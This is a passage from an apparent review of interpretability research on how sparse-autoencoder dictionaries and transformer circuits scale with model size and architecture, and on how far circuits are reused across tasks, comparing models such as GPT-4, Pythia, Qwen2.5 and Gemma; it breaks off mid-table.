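Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares how much the loss rises with the reconstruction and how much it rises when the activations are set to zero. Setting them to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

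Gao and colleagues also describe a dictionary of 34 million latents from Anthropic, of which only 12 million were alive. They count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Some "dead" latents could represent rarer properties, although many are failures of training. With better initialisation and an extra training term, only 7% of the latents in OpenAI's dictionary were dead. That left about 15 million alive, more than in Anthropic's dictionary, which was twice the size. These counts come from different models and methods, so they are weak evidence of which model had more features.

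More recent projects cover many layers and models instead of building one very large dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models.

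| Project | Language model | Latents per dictionary | How the size was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | Up to 16 million | As part of a study of scaling |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | Same range for all five models |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | Same range for all five models |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 32,000 | 16 times the stream's width |
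| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 64,000 | 16 times the stream's width |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 32,000 and 128,000 | 16 and 64 times the stream's width |

These dictionary sizes don't measure how many features a model has. In Gemma Scope 2, a model with 27 billion parameters gets the same range of dictionaries as one a hundred times smaller. In Qwen-Scope, the smaller dictionary for the 30-billion-parameter model has half as many latents as the smaller one for the 8-billion-parameter model, because the larger model has a narrower residual stream. The larger model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters on each token.

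### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can contain more latents for the same feature. In feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023, one broad latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. A latent for legal text might split into separate latents for contracts, court rulings and statutes. Larger dictionaries also include some features that smaller ones miss. McDougall and colleagues list both effects among the open problems for their dictionaries, including how much a dictionary misses and how much this matters. The extra latents in a larger dictionary could therefore include both finer divisions of the same features and features that the smaller one missed.

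Absorption makes general features look more specialised than they are. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that begin with S and another for snakes. The word "snake" should activate both. But training penalises or limits the number of active latents, so it favours a snake latent that also includes the "begins with S" direction. The general latent then does not activate on "snake", and appears to represent words that begin with S, with odd exceptions. The language model may still have a single general feature that it uses for all of these words.

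More training data does not necessarily fix this. Koriagin and colleagues varied the number of different activations in the training data while keeping the total amount of training fixed. As the number grew, reconstruction improved and then levelled off. Absorption did not steadily improve, and it got worse in the dictionaries with about 32,000 and 64,000 latents. So a dictionary can get better at reconstructing activations without getting better at separating features.

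One possible remedy is to train nested dictionaries, in which the first few thousand latents must reconstruct the activations by themselves, as must the first few tens of thousands, and so on. This encourages some latents to stay general. Google DeepMind used the technique for Gemma Scope 2 and reports that it resolves some flaws in the earlier Gemma Scope dictionaries, though McDougall and colleagues leave open whether it solves feature splitting. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) found that nested dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B gave better reconstructions than ordinary dictionaries cut down to the same size, but the latents in the ordinary ones were easier to interpret.

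### Does the feature count ever level off?

Bereska and colleagues asked whether the number of features found keeps rising as dictionaries get larger, much as the measured length of a coastline rises, potentially without limit, as the ruler gets shorter. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three simple tasks that each involved working out whether the sum of a few bits was odd or even. They then trained dictionaries with between half and 16 times as many latents as the network had neurons.

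They did not simply count latents. Their measure takes each latent's share q of the total activity and computes

effective features = exp( −Σ q_i ln q_i )

Four equally active latents count as 4. If one accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each, they count as about 1.2.

With a strong enough penalty on activity, this number levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty ten times weaker, it kept rising at every size tested, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to splitting. With a very strong penalty, the features disappeared. A stable count is therefore possible in principle. But the researchers could recognise a sensible penalty because they knew roughly how many features these toy tasks required, and nobody knows that for a large language model.

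The measure also gives little weight to rare latents, which the specialisation view expects larger models to add. In one MLP block of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active at some point, but the effective count was 5,600. Neither number is clearly the right one, because the first includes latents that hardly ever matter and the second could stay nearly constant as a model acquired thousands of rare features.

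A model can become more capable without gaining features. Bereska and colleagues also followed a small network as it learned modular addition. Its effective feature count fell sharply when it changed from memorising answers to using a general method. This was one network learning one task, but it illustrates how a general mechanism can replace many specialised ones with no change in the network's size.

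The amount of training data also limits which features a dictionary can include. A feature that occurs in a fraction p of activations has a (1 − p)^U chance of never appearing among U independent training activations. For a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens, this chance is about 67% with 40 million activations and 4% with 320 million. Training on the same activations repeatedly does not change it. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so Koriagin and colleagues use the formula only as motivation.

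In their largest training runs, the number of different activations required was roughly proportional to the size of the dictionary. About 16,000 latents required between 20 and 40 million activations, and about 128,000 required between 160 and 320 million. If the same proportion held, 16 million latents would require 20 to 40 billion, close to the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used. That is a long extrapolation, but it gives an idea of how much data it takes to search for rare features. A dictionary may therefore lack a feature that the language model has because of the data the dictionary was trained on.

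### Features that use up many latents

Researchers usually interpret a dictionary by assuming that each feature is a single direction, which can be present to a greater or lesser degree. But some features seem to have more complicated shapes, and these are called feature manifolds. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A dictionary can represent that circle with two or three latents, or with dozens that are each active on a short stretch of it.

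Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what this could do to a feature count. They adapted Brill's theory of how networks divide their capacity between tasks, and applied it to how an autoencoder divides N latents between features. Feature i occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+a), as in the quantization model. If it receives n_i latents, the remaining error on it is n_i^−b, so a small b means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. Training aims to minimise

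Σ p_i × n_i^−b, where the n_i add up to N

At the best allocation, moving one latent from any feature to any other would bring no gain. The benefit of one more latent for feature i is proportional to p_i × n_i^−(1+b), and setting this equal for all features gives

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+b)) ∝ i^−(1+a)/(1+b)

If b is larger than a, this allocation falls off slowly, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If b is smaller than a, it falls off so quickly that the commonest features take most of the latents. The number of features found then grows only as

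N^((1+b)/(1+a))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, for example, a dictionary with ten times as many latents would find only about 5.4 times as many features. The problem can arise even if only one feature is a manifold. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Whether real dictionaries behave like this depends on a and b, and Michaud, Gorton and McGrath leave the question open. They speculatively estimate a from the exponents of language models' scaling laws, which range from about 0.07 to 0.34. To estimate b, they trained autoencoders on artificial manifolds, and found that it was about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. With these figures, a dictionary ten times larger would find between about 6 and 9.6 times as many features, so the effect could be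 serious or barely noticeable.

Their best evidence against the problem comes from more realistic shapes. A feature can vary in strength as well as position, which turns a circle into a thick ring. On shapes like this, the error stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, leaving the rest of the dictionary free for other features. They also looked for groups of nearly identical latents in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, since these would suggest that many latents were covering one manifold. They found few, and in the dictionary they examined closely, each such latent was paired with a dead one. In an image model, many more latents had near-duplicates, but training may have produced the same latent more than once.

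Measuring how often latents are active doesn't settle the value of a. In the dictionaries that Peter and Søgaard trained on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, latent frequency fell with rank at a slope between −1.00 and −1.20 over the middle of the range, and more steeply among the rarest latents. This would fit an a between 0 and 0.2. But Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 in two of the original Gemma Scope dictionaries, whereas any positive a requires a slope steeper than −1. The frequencies evidently depend on how researchers train the dictionary and which activations they use, as well as on the language model's features.

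### The part that dictionaries do not explain

The floor of 0.20 in the GPT-4 formula could come from vast numbers of features too rare for any dictionary so far to capture. It could also come from structure that a sum of a few directions cannot reproduce. Gao and colleagues did not initially expect a floor, and suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, including noise with no pattern.

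In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation. A sum of a few directions can match a flat surface exactly but can only approximate a curved one, much as a flat map distorts a globe. They compared 844 dictionaries across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated how quickly the error fell as dictionaries grew, how many dimensions the activations locally occupied, and how strongly the surface containing the activations curved.

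The benefit of a larger dictionary varied a lot between layers. It was low in the middle of the network and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, where the exponent was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's. Gao and colleagues studied a layer at that depth, so their formula may overestimate the benefit at other layers. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in exponents between layers, and it still predicted most of the variation when the researchers left individual layers out of the fit.

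Curvature and dimension tend to rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial surfaces on which the two varied independently. On most of these surfaces, dimension accounted for 82% of the variation in how quickly results improved as dictionaries grew. Curvature best predicted the error that remained with the largest dictionary, accounting for 51% of the variation. On perfectly flat surfaces, almost no error remained.

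This makes unexplained activity weaker evidence of undiscovered features. If part of the remainder comes from curvature, that part would persist even with a dictionary that included every feature. The evidence is less complete for real language models than for the artificial surfaces. Most layers had dictionaries of only two sizes, and the researchers could estimate a floor at just six layers. They do not claim that the remainder would persist with an infinitely large dictionary.

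Whatever its cause, the remainder contains something that the language model uses and that no count of latents includes. Zaher and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing activations with a dictionary's reconstruction raised the model's loss several times more than a random change of the same size did.

### Why more features can mean more reuse

Suppose a small model has 1,000 features, of which 200 serve several tasks, and a larger model has 10,000, of which 4,000 do. The larger model has more specialised features, 6,000 compared with 800, but its shared proportion is also twice as high, at 40% compared with 20%. A dictionary that counted the features perfectly would show the same tenfold growth if the shared proportion had fallen.

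The result also depends on whether researchers count features or how often they are used. If frequencies follow the quantization model with a = 0.1, the 1,000 most common features out of a million account for about 69% of all use. Adding nine million rarer features lowers this share only to about 65%, so most of the model's activity still involves a small common core even though nearly every feature is specialised.

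New features can also rely on existing circuits. A model that learns 500 more capital cities may need 500 more features, but it could retrieve all of them with the attention heads it already used for Paris and Rome. Its dictionary of features would grow, and those heads would handle more inputs. Michaud and colleagues also suggest that skills may form a hierarchy in which some depend on others. Each rare skill a model learned would then increase the reuse of the common skills it depends on.

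How rarely a latent is active is also separate from how narrow its use is. A latent for Python indentation might be active on millions of tokens, all in computer code, while a much rarer latent for a contradiction between two statements might matter in law, medicine and fiction. Dictionary size and latent frequency don't measure this difference, so researchers have to compare the parts a model uses on different tasks.

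## The view that architecture matters more than size

A model's design may affect its circuits more than its size does. Researchers can test this by tracing the circuit for one task in models of different sizes and checking whether it spreads over more components in larger models. A more spread-out circuit is harder to isolate and more likely to share components with other circuits. If circuits spread with size only in some designs, a trend found in one family of models may not hold in another.

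### From Chinchilla to Pythia

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) applied standard circuit analysis methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on the task of choosing the right letter in multiple-choice questions. Because the logits are essentially a sum of contributions from every component, the researchers could calculate how much each component directly raised the correct letter's score. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLP blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching in those 45 together recovered most of the model's performance.

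So a very large model can produce its answer through fewer than 1% of its components. But these 45 components are only the end of the circuit, and they depend on earlier heads that collect the content of the right answer. There is also no circuit in a smaller model to compare them with, because the versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter only 25% and 26% of the time, no better than guessing. The largest version was right 68% of the time.

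Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks that small models can do. They studied Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks, such as completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name and making a verb agree with its subject. For each model, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

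On the name task, researchers found much the same algorithm in every Pythia model tested from 160 million parameters up. It resembled GPT-2's circuit for the same task, except that the attention heads that lower the scores of repeated words helped performance in Pythia but hurt it in GPT-2. The smallest of these Pythia models lacked one type of head that the others used. Individual heads changed roles during training, but the algorithm stayed the same.

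The circuits had more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72 for the name task and for verb agreement, 0.9 for a task about years, and 0.6 for a task about pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the result for the task about years is significant. Larger models also have more components in total, so a circuit can gain components while making up a smaller share of the model.

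*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both architecture and size. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. The search method removed a connection between components if removing it changed the model's output by less than a cut-off.

| Pythia model | Layers × heads per layer | Possible connections | Share kept | Connections kept | Cut-off |
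|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 32.9% | about 440 | 0.00158 |
| 160 million | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 12.2% | about 1,400 | 0.00063 |
| 410 million | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 4.3% | about 3,500 | 0.00025 |
| 1 billion | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 9.4% | about 940 | 0.00158 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2.6% | about 2,100 | 0.00063 |

The 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers and heads than the 410-million one, and its circuit has about a quarter as many connections. The smaller circuit may be an effect of the model's shape, but it may also reflect the different cut-offs used for the two models, since moving the cut-off by one step changed circuit size by a factor of two or three. In fairer comparisons, between models with the same cut-off, the number of connections rose by half from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a ninefold increase in model size. It roughly doubled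 from 70 million to 1 billion, although the smallest model often failed the task. On this evidence, the circuit grows much more slowly than the model.

Makou and colleagues also ran the search several times on the same kind of input and found different circuits that worked equally well. A circuit's size therefore depends partly on the search, and small differences in size between models may not be meaningful.

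### Multi-head and grouped-query attention

All the Pythia models use the same kind of attention, so comparing them with each other cannot show what a different kind would do. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares them with Qwen2.5, a model family that uses grouped-query attention.

Every attention head works with three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far to decide how much weight each one gets. It then adds up their values in those proportions:

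output of head i = softmax(Q_i K_iᵀ / √d) V_i

Q_i, K_i and V_i hold the queries, keys and values for all the tokens, d is the length of each query, and softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. In standard multi-head attention, each head computes its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, r heads share one set:

output of head i = softmax(Q_i K_gᵀ / √d) V_g, where g = i / r, rounded down

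Each group of r heads shares one set of keys and values. If r is 6, heads 0 to 5 use one set and heads 6 to 11 use the next. Developers adopted this design to save memory, because a model stores the keys and values for every token it has processed so far, and sharing them cuts this storage by a factor of r.

The six heads in a group can still attend to different tokens, because each has its own queries. But they all copy from the same values, so removing those values disables all six. Venkatesh argues that sharing values creates bottlenecks that multi-head attention lacks, and that circuits in grouped-query models are therefore more concentrated.

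### How many heads it takes to break a task

Venkatesh tested three models from each family on three tasks: the name task that Tigges and colleagues had used, induction, and factual recall. Induction means continuing a repeated pattern, so after "A B … A" the model should predict B, even when A and B are random tokens. Factual recall used 493 short prompts such as "The capital of France is". For each task, he counted how many heads he had to remove, starting with the highest-scoring, before performance fell by 80%. A low count means the task depends heavily on a few heads.

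He ran the factual recall task on two sets of questions, those that every model in a family could answer and those that the model being studied could answer.

| Model | Attention heads | Names | Induction | Facts known to the whole family | Facts known to this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
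| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen2.5-7B loses induction after six removals, whereas Pythia-1.4B, a fifth of its size, loses it only after 22. Within Qwen2.5, a fourteenfold increase in parameters makes little difference. The same head also ranked first for both sets of facts in the Qwen2.5 models, while the top head changed in the two larger Pythia models. Venkatesh concludes that the type of attention predicts a circuit's concentration more reliably than parameter count does. He considers this good news for monitoring, since most deployed frontier models already share keys and values in this or a similar way.

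Some of the Pythia results fit this conclusion poorly. Venkatesh describes circuits in multi-head models as spread over tens to hundreds of heads, but on the name task, removing two to five was enough. On the facts that each model knew, the number of removals needed fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as Pythia grew, even though the models all use the same kind of attention.

Pythia-160M could not do the induction task in Venkatesh's test, so removing heads could not make its performance worse, and its entry for induction does not measure circuit size. However, Makou and colleagues found that every Pythia model above 70 million parameters copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time. Their prompts repeated five words instead of one, which gave the model a clearer pattern to continue. Pythia-160M's failure may therefore reflect Venkatesh's prompt more than the model.

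The factual result for Qwen2.5-0.5B is also uncertain, because Venkatesh lists one removal in the table but writes in the text that the model needed eight. Eight seems more likely. The model began with 54% of the 493 facts correct, and removing every head in two of its layers, including the layer with the most important head, still left 12.7%. That is a fall of about 77%, so it would be surprising if removing one head had caused a fall of 80%. The difference matters because Venkatesh reports that between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, factual recall suddenly comes to depend on a single bottleneck. If the smallest model also needs only one removal, the bottleneck moves but the circuit becomes no more concentrated.

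*Architecture, Not Scale* is a preprint from May 2026. It is listed on the website of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. No one seems to have published a reply.

### What one removal takes away

A removal is a bigger intervention in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia because it disables a group of six or seven attention heads instead of one. That group is half the heads in a layer of the two smaller Qwen2.5 models and a quarter in the largest. This alone accounts for some of the difference between the families.

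Shared keys and values could explain the whole difference between Qwen2.5 and Pythia on induction. If the six removals in each Qwen2.5 model all hit different groups, they disabled 36 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 22 and 28 in the two Pythia models. If some removals hit the same group, they disabled fewer heads, and Qwen2.5 may still be more concentrated. Counting shared sets of keys and values gives a similar result. Six sets are 11% of the 56 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 5% of the 112 in Qwen2.5-7B, while the heads removed from the two Pythia models are 6% and 3% of their totals.

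Other methods give different counts for multi-head models too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) selected heads by how strongly they attended to the token after the earlier "A", then removed them together. In Pythia-1B, about six heads accounted for the full effect, but the model had predicted the right token only 4% of the time before the removal, so there was little performance to lose. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) found more redundancy in GPT-2, which also uses multi-head attention. Removing its five known induction heads cut copying by 61%, and it took removing 30 heads to cut it by 95%. Removing 30 random heads from the same layers typically cut it by only 2%.

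The number of heads Venkatesh had to remove to break a task reflects how much backup its circuit has more than how large the circuit is. A circuit of ten heads that work in sequence scores 1, because losing any one of them breaks it, whereas backup heads raise the score. Tigges and colleagues instead measured the smallest set of components that is enough to do the task. This may be why their circuits for the name task grew with Pythia's size while Venkatesh's counts went from 5 to 2 to 3.

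### The bottleneck in the first layer

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important heads for both the name and fact tasks were in layer 0, the first layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same head ranked first for both. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads were neighbours that share keys and values, so removing one disables the other. Working out who received a drink and recalling the capital of France have little in common except that both require the model to process the prompt, so these heads may do something needed to process any prompt.

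There is independent evidence that the earliest layers do this kind of general work. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that when layers were deleted one at a time, only the first was crucial. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that models kept 72–95% of their accuracy when a layer was deleted or two neighbouring layers were swapped, and that models with more layers were more robust. They suggest that the first stage of processing joins pieces of words into larger units. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that in twelve models this begins when a few early attention heads carry a signal from one piece of a word to the next and the MLP block combines the two.

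If the layer-0 head in Qwen2.5 has a job like this, it is a component that all tasks reuse rather than a circuit for any one of them, and removing it would damage nearly every task. Venkatesh's control does not rule this out. He removed a random head from a middle layer and saw no damage, but such a head probably would not do the first layer's work anyway. A specificity test like Li and Subramani's would be more informative because it would show whether removing the layer-0 head harms its supposed task more than others.

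Removing the head made the two smaller Qwen2.5 models prefer the wrong name on the name task. If the removal had only erased information about which name was correct, the models should have had no preference, so it may have disrupted more than the name circuit.

General work in the first layer can't explain all the results. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the top head for names is in the last layer. In the larger models, the heads that attend most strongly to the repeated pattern in induction are in the middle layers. Pythia also did not have the same weakness, since removing all the attention heads in any one layer of its two larger models reduced accuracy on the shared facts by at most 30%. So the families differ in how much depends on attention in the first layer, whatever the reason.

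*HydraHead* (2026) provides a better-controlled example of one task depending on a few heads, in Qwen3-1.7B, which also uses grouped-query attention. Removing about 1% of the model's 448 heads destroyed its ability to retrieve a detail from a long text, while removing random heads did much less harm. The important heads were scattered over many layers. Without a matching model that uses multi-head attention, this result does not show that grouped-query attention causes the concentration.

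### Neurons and directions

Whether a circuit is concentrated also depends on the unit used to describe it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B through individual neurons. Earlier work had often compared features from sparse autoencoders with the output of the MLP block. Using the neurons inside the block instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

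With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. This made neuron circuits about as small as circuits built from a sparse autoencoder's latents. The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, because the attention heads worked normally throughout. Still, a task can involve many MLP blocks but use only a tiny fraction of their neurons.

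Arora and colleagues found the same advantage for neurons in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They compared ways to describe a circuit but did not measure how the circuit grew from the smaller model to the larger. They suggest newer designs may favour compact circuits. Many current MLP blocks multiply two signals together, so one can switch the other off, and mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of their MLP blocks. This is a plausible reason to expect architecture to matter, but they did not test it.

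Wang found that deleting two well-chosen directions from the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-6.9B removed 89.5% of the model's copying ability. In the same model, Venkatesh had to remove 28 heads. Induction in this model is therefore spread across many heads but largely concentrated in two directions.

The deletion also shows why a bottleneck is not necessarily a circuit. The model stopped copying, but it also stopped doing nearly everything else. Its loss on ordinary text rose by 8.6 nats, so the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell by a factor of about 5,000. The damage was more selective in GPT-2, where two directions accounted for 92% of copying and the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 5.

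### Changing the design while keeping the data

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods as well as attention. He also gave Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 questions to answer, with 84 shared facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5. He says that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would take matched models trained with and without it. None of the studies described here includes such a pair.

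Xu's results bear on this view a little more directly. For each model, Xu counted the heads that attended to the induction position more than expected by chance. The share was nearly the same in Pythia-160M (18.1%) and the larger Pythia-410M (18.5%). Among models that use about 1 billion parameters per token, it was 4.7% in OLMo, 25.8% in Pythia and 27.3% in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Xu lists the same data source for OLMo and OLMoE, so data is a less likely explanation for the gap between them. But OLMoE has 7 billion parameters in total, and Xu links the share to how many heads in a model attend mainly to the first token. The comparison supports the view that models of similar size can differ greatly inside, though it doesn't identify which part of the design is responsible.

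The clearest controlled evidence concerns a different change, weight sparsity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

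A sparse model that predicted code as well as an ordinary one had circuits about 16 times smaller. One circuit for closing strings had only 12 parts and 9 connections. Removing the few parts in a circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Because the two models had the same data and general ability, the difference is much easier to attribute to the constraint on the weights. However, researchers imposed this constraint to get simple circuits, so the result is not evidence about designs that developers choose for other reasons.

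Size also mattered in this experiment. When the researchers widened a model but kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. The wider model had more neurons with fewer connections each, so a single neuron had to serve several purposes less often. Widening an ordinary model also adds many more connections, so it may not bring the same benefit.

The method has so far worked only in small models. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider sparse models unlikely ever to match the most capable models, because sparse models are so inefficient to train and run. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still lists the size limit and the extra computation as obstacles.

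## Whether different tasks use the same circuits

A small circuit for one task may also be part of the circuits for many others. To find out, researchers trace the circuits for several tasks in the same model and compare them.

### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reported the first strong case of reuse between tasks that look different. It compared the name task, in which the model works out who received a drink, with a task in which the model names the colour of one of three objects, such as the pencil when given a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name but gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. It always chose one of the three listed colours, so guessing among them would have scored 33%.

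Both circuits start by detecting a repetition. In the name task, which GPT-2 Medium solves in much the same way as GPT-2 Small, inhibition heads then direct attention away from the repeated name, and mover heads copy the other name. In the colour task, heads detect that "pencil" appears in both the list and the question. Content-gatherer heads then pass on which object the question is about, which directs the mover heads to the colour they copy.

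The two circuits shared 25 attention heads. Three content-gatherer heads appeared only in the colour circuit. Three inhibition heads and one negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, appeared only in the name circuit. The circuits therefore shared 25 of the 32 heads that appeared in either one, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would have an overlap of about 0.04. The comparison left out MLP blocks.

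Circuits for different tasks do not always overlap. Merullo and colleagues point out that the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to choose a later year than the one in the prompt shares essentially no heads with its name circuit.

The researchers then tried to repair the colour circuit. The inhibition heads were active on this task, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of focusing on the wrong ones. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

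The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so the gain does not show that the model could have solved the task by itself. The result for the negative mover head is unsurprising, since that head directly lowers the scores of the colours it attends to. The inhibition heads provide better evidence of reuse because they act mainly through the mover heads. After the change, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The connection between the inhibition heads and the mover heads therefore worked on a task where the model does not normally use it well.

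Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about the question reaches the inhibition heads too late, because the content-gatherer heads are in much the same layers. A deeper model might have more inhibition heads in later layers and could then use the same mechanism for both tasks. Reuse could increase with size in this way, but they did not test it.

### Sequences and string edits

Tasks can also share a concept, such as order. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) traced how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. Four attention heads mattered for all three. Removing any one of them from the circuit lowered performance by 28% to 79%, depending on the head and the task.

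These heads seem to do the same job in each task, which is stronger evidence of reuse than their presence in all three circuits. One head links neighbouring members of a sequence if they are in order. When a prompt contained months in order and numerals out of order, it linked the months but not the numerals. Another head attends to the latest member and raises the score of the next member, although most of that increase appears to come from an MLP block.

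Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B. Removing the heads they had identified for each sequence task broke two-digit addition and subtraction on 92–100% of prompts, compared with 20–33% when they removed random heads. Arithmetic therefore depends on some of the same heads as counting. But all of these prompts involve numbers or ordered sequences, so the comparison does not show whether the heads are specific to mathematics or do something that most tasks need.

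In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a model with 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing a string, and identified circuits made of finer units, individual activations. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its two ends and shifting it by one place each contained about 16% of the model's activations. Each pair of these circuits overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42, whereas random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.09.

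Yet the circuit for reversing a string swapped the ends correctly only 1% of the time and never shifted a string correctly. Two circuits can therefore have many parts in common without either being able to do the other's task. Sometimes only one of the two can do the other's task. The circuit for writing a string twice could copy it once with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit could not write it twice.

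Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by keeping every part that appeared in either one. They tested the circuits for writing a string twice and for reversing it on a third task, repeating just the last symbol. The two circuits succeeded 6% and 0% of the time on their own, but the combined circuit succeeded 78% of the time. This suggests that the model builds some operations from common parts. However, the combined circuit reversed strings correctly only 10% of the time, compared with 96% for the reversal circuit alone, so combining circuits can weaken an ability that one of them had. The model was also trained only on related operations and their combinations, which makes common parts especially useful.

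### Removing another task's circuit

All these studies looked for shared circuits between tasks that seemed likely to need similar steps, so they did not establish whether unrelated tasks would share just as much. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about objects' colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. Their five models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

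The researchers used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG is the form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that divides credit for the answer among the parts of each layer, one layer at a time. To build each task's circuit, the researchers took the top 10% of parts on each of 1,000 prompts and kept those that recurred on at least half of the prompts. They then tested the effect of removing parts on 200 other prompts.

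Reuse across inputs is the share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit, averaged over prompts. If 70 components matter for one addition problem and 62 of them are in the addition circuit, reuse for that problem is 89%.

| Unit and method | Median reuse across inputs | Extra harm compared with removing a random set | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% of accuracy | 0.7 points |
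| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 11% of accuracy | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% of accuracy | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% of accuracy | 26.8 points |

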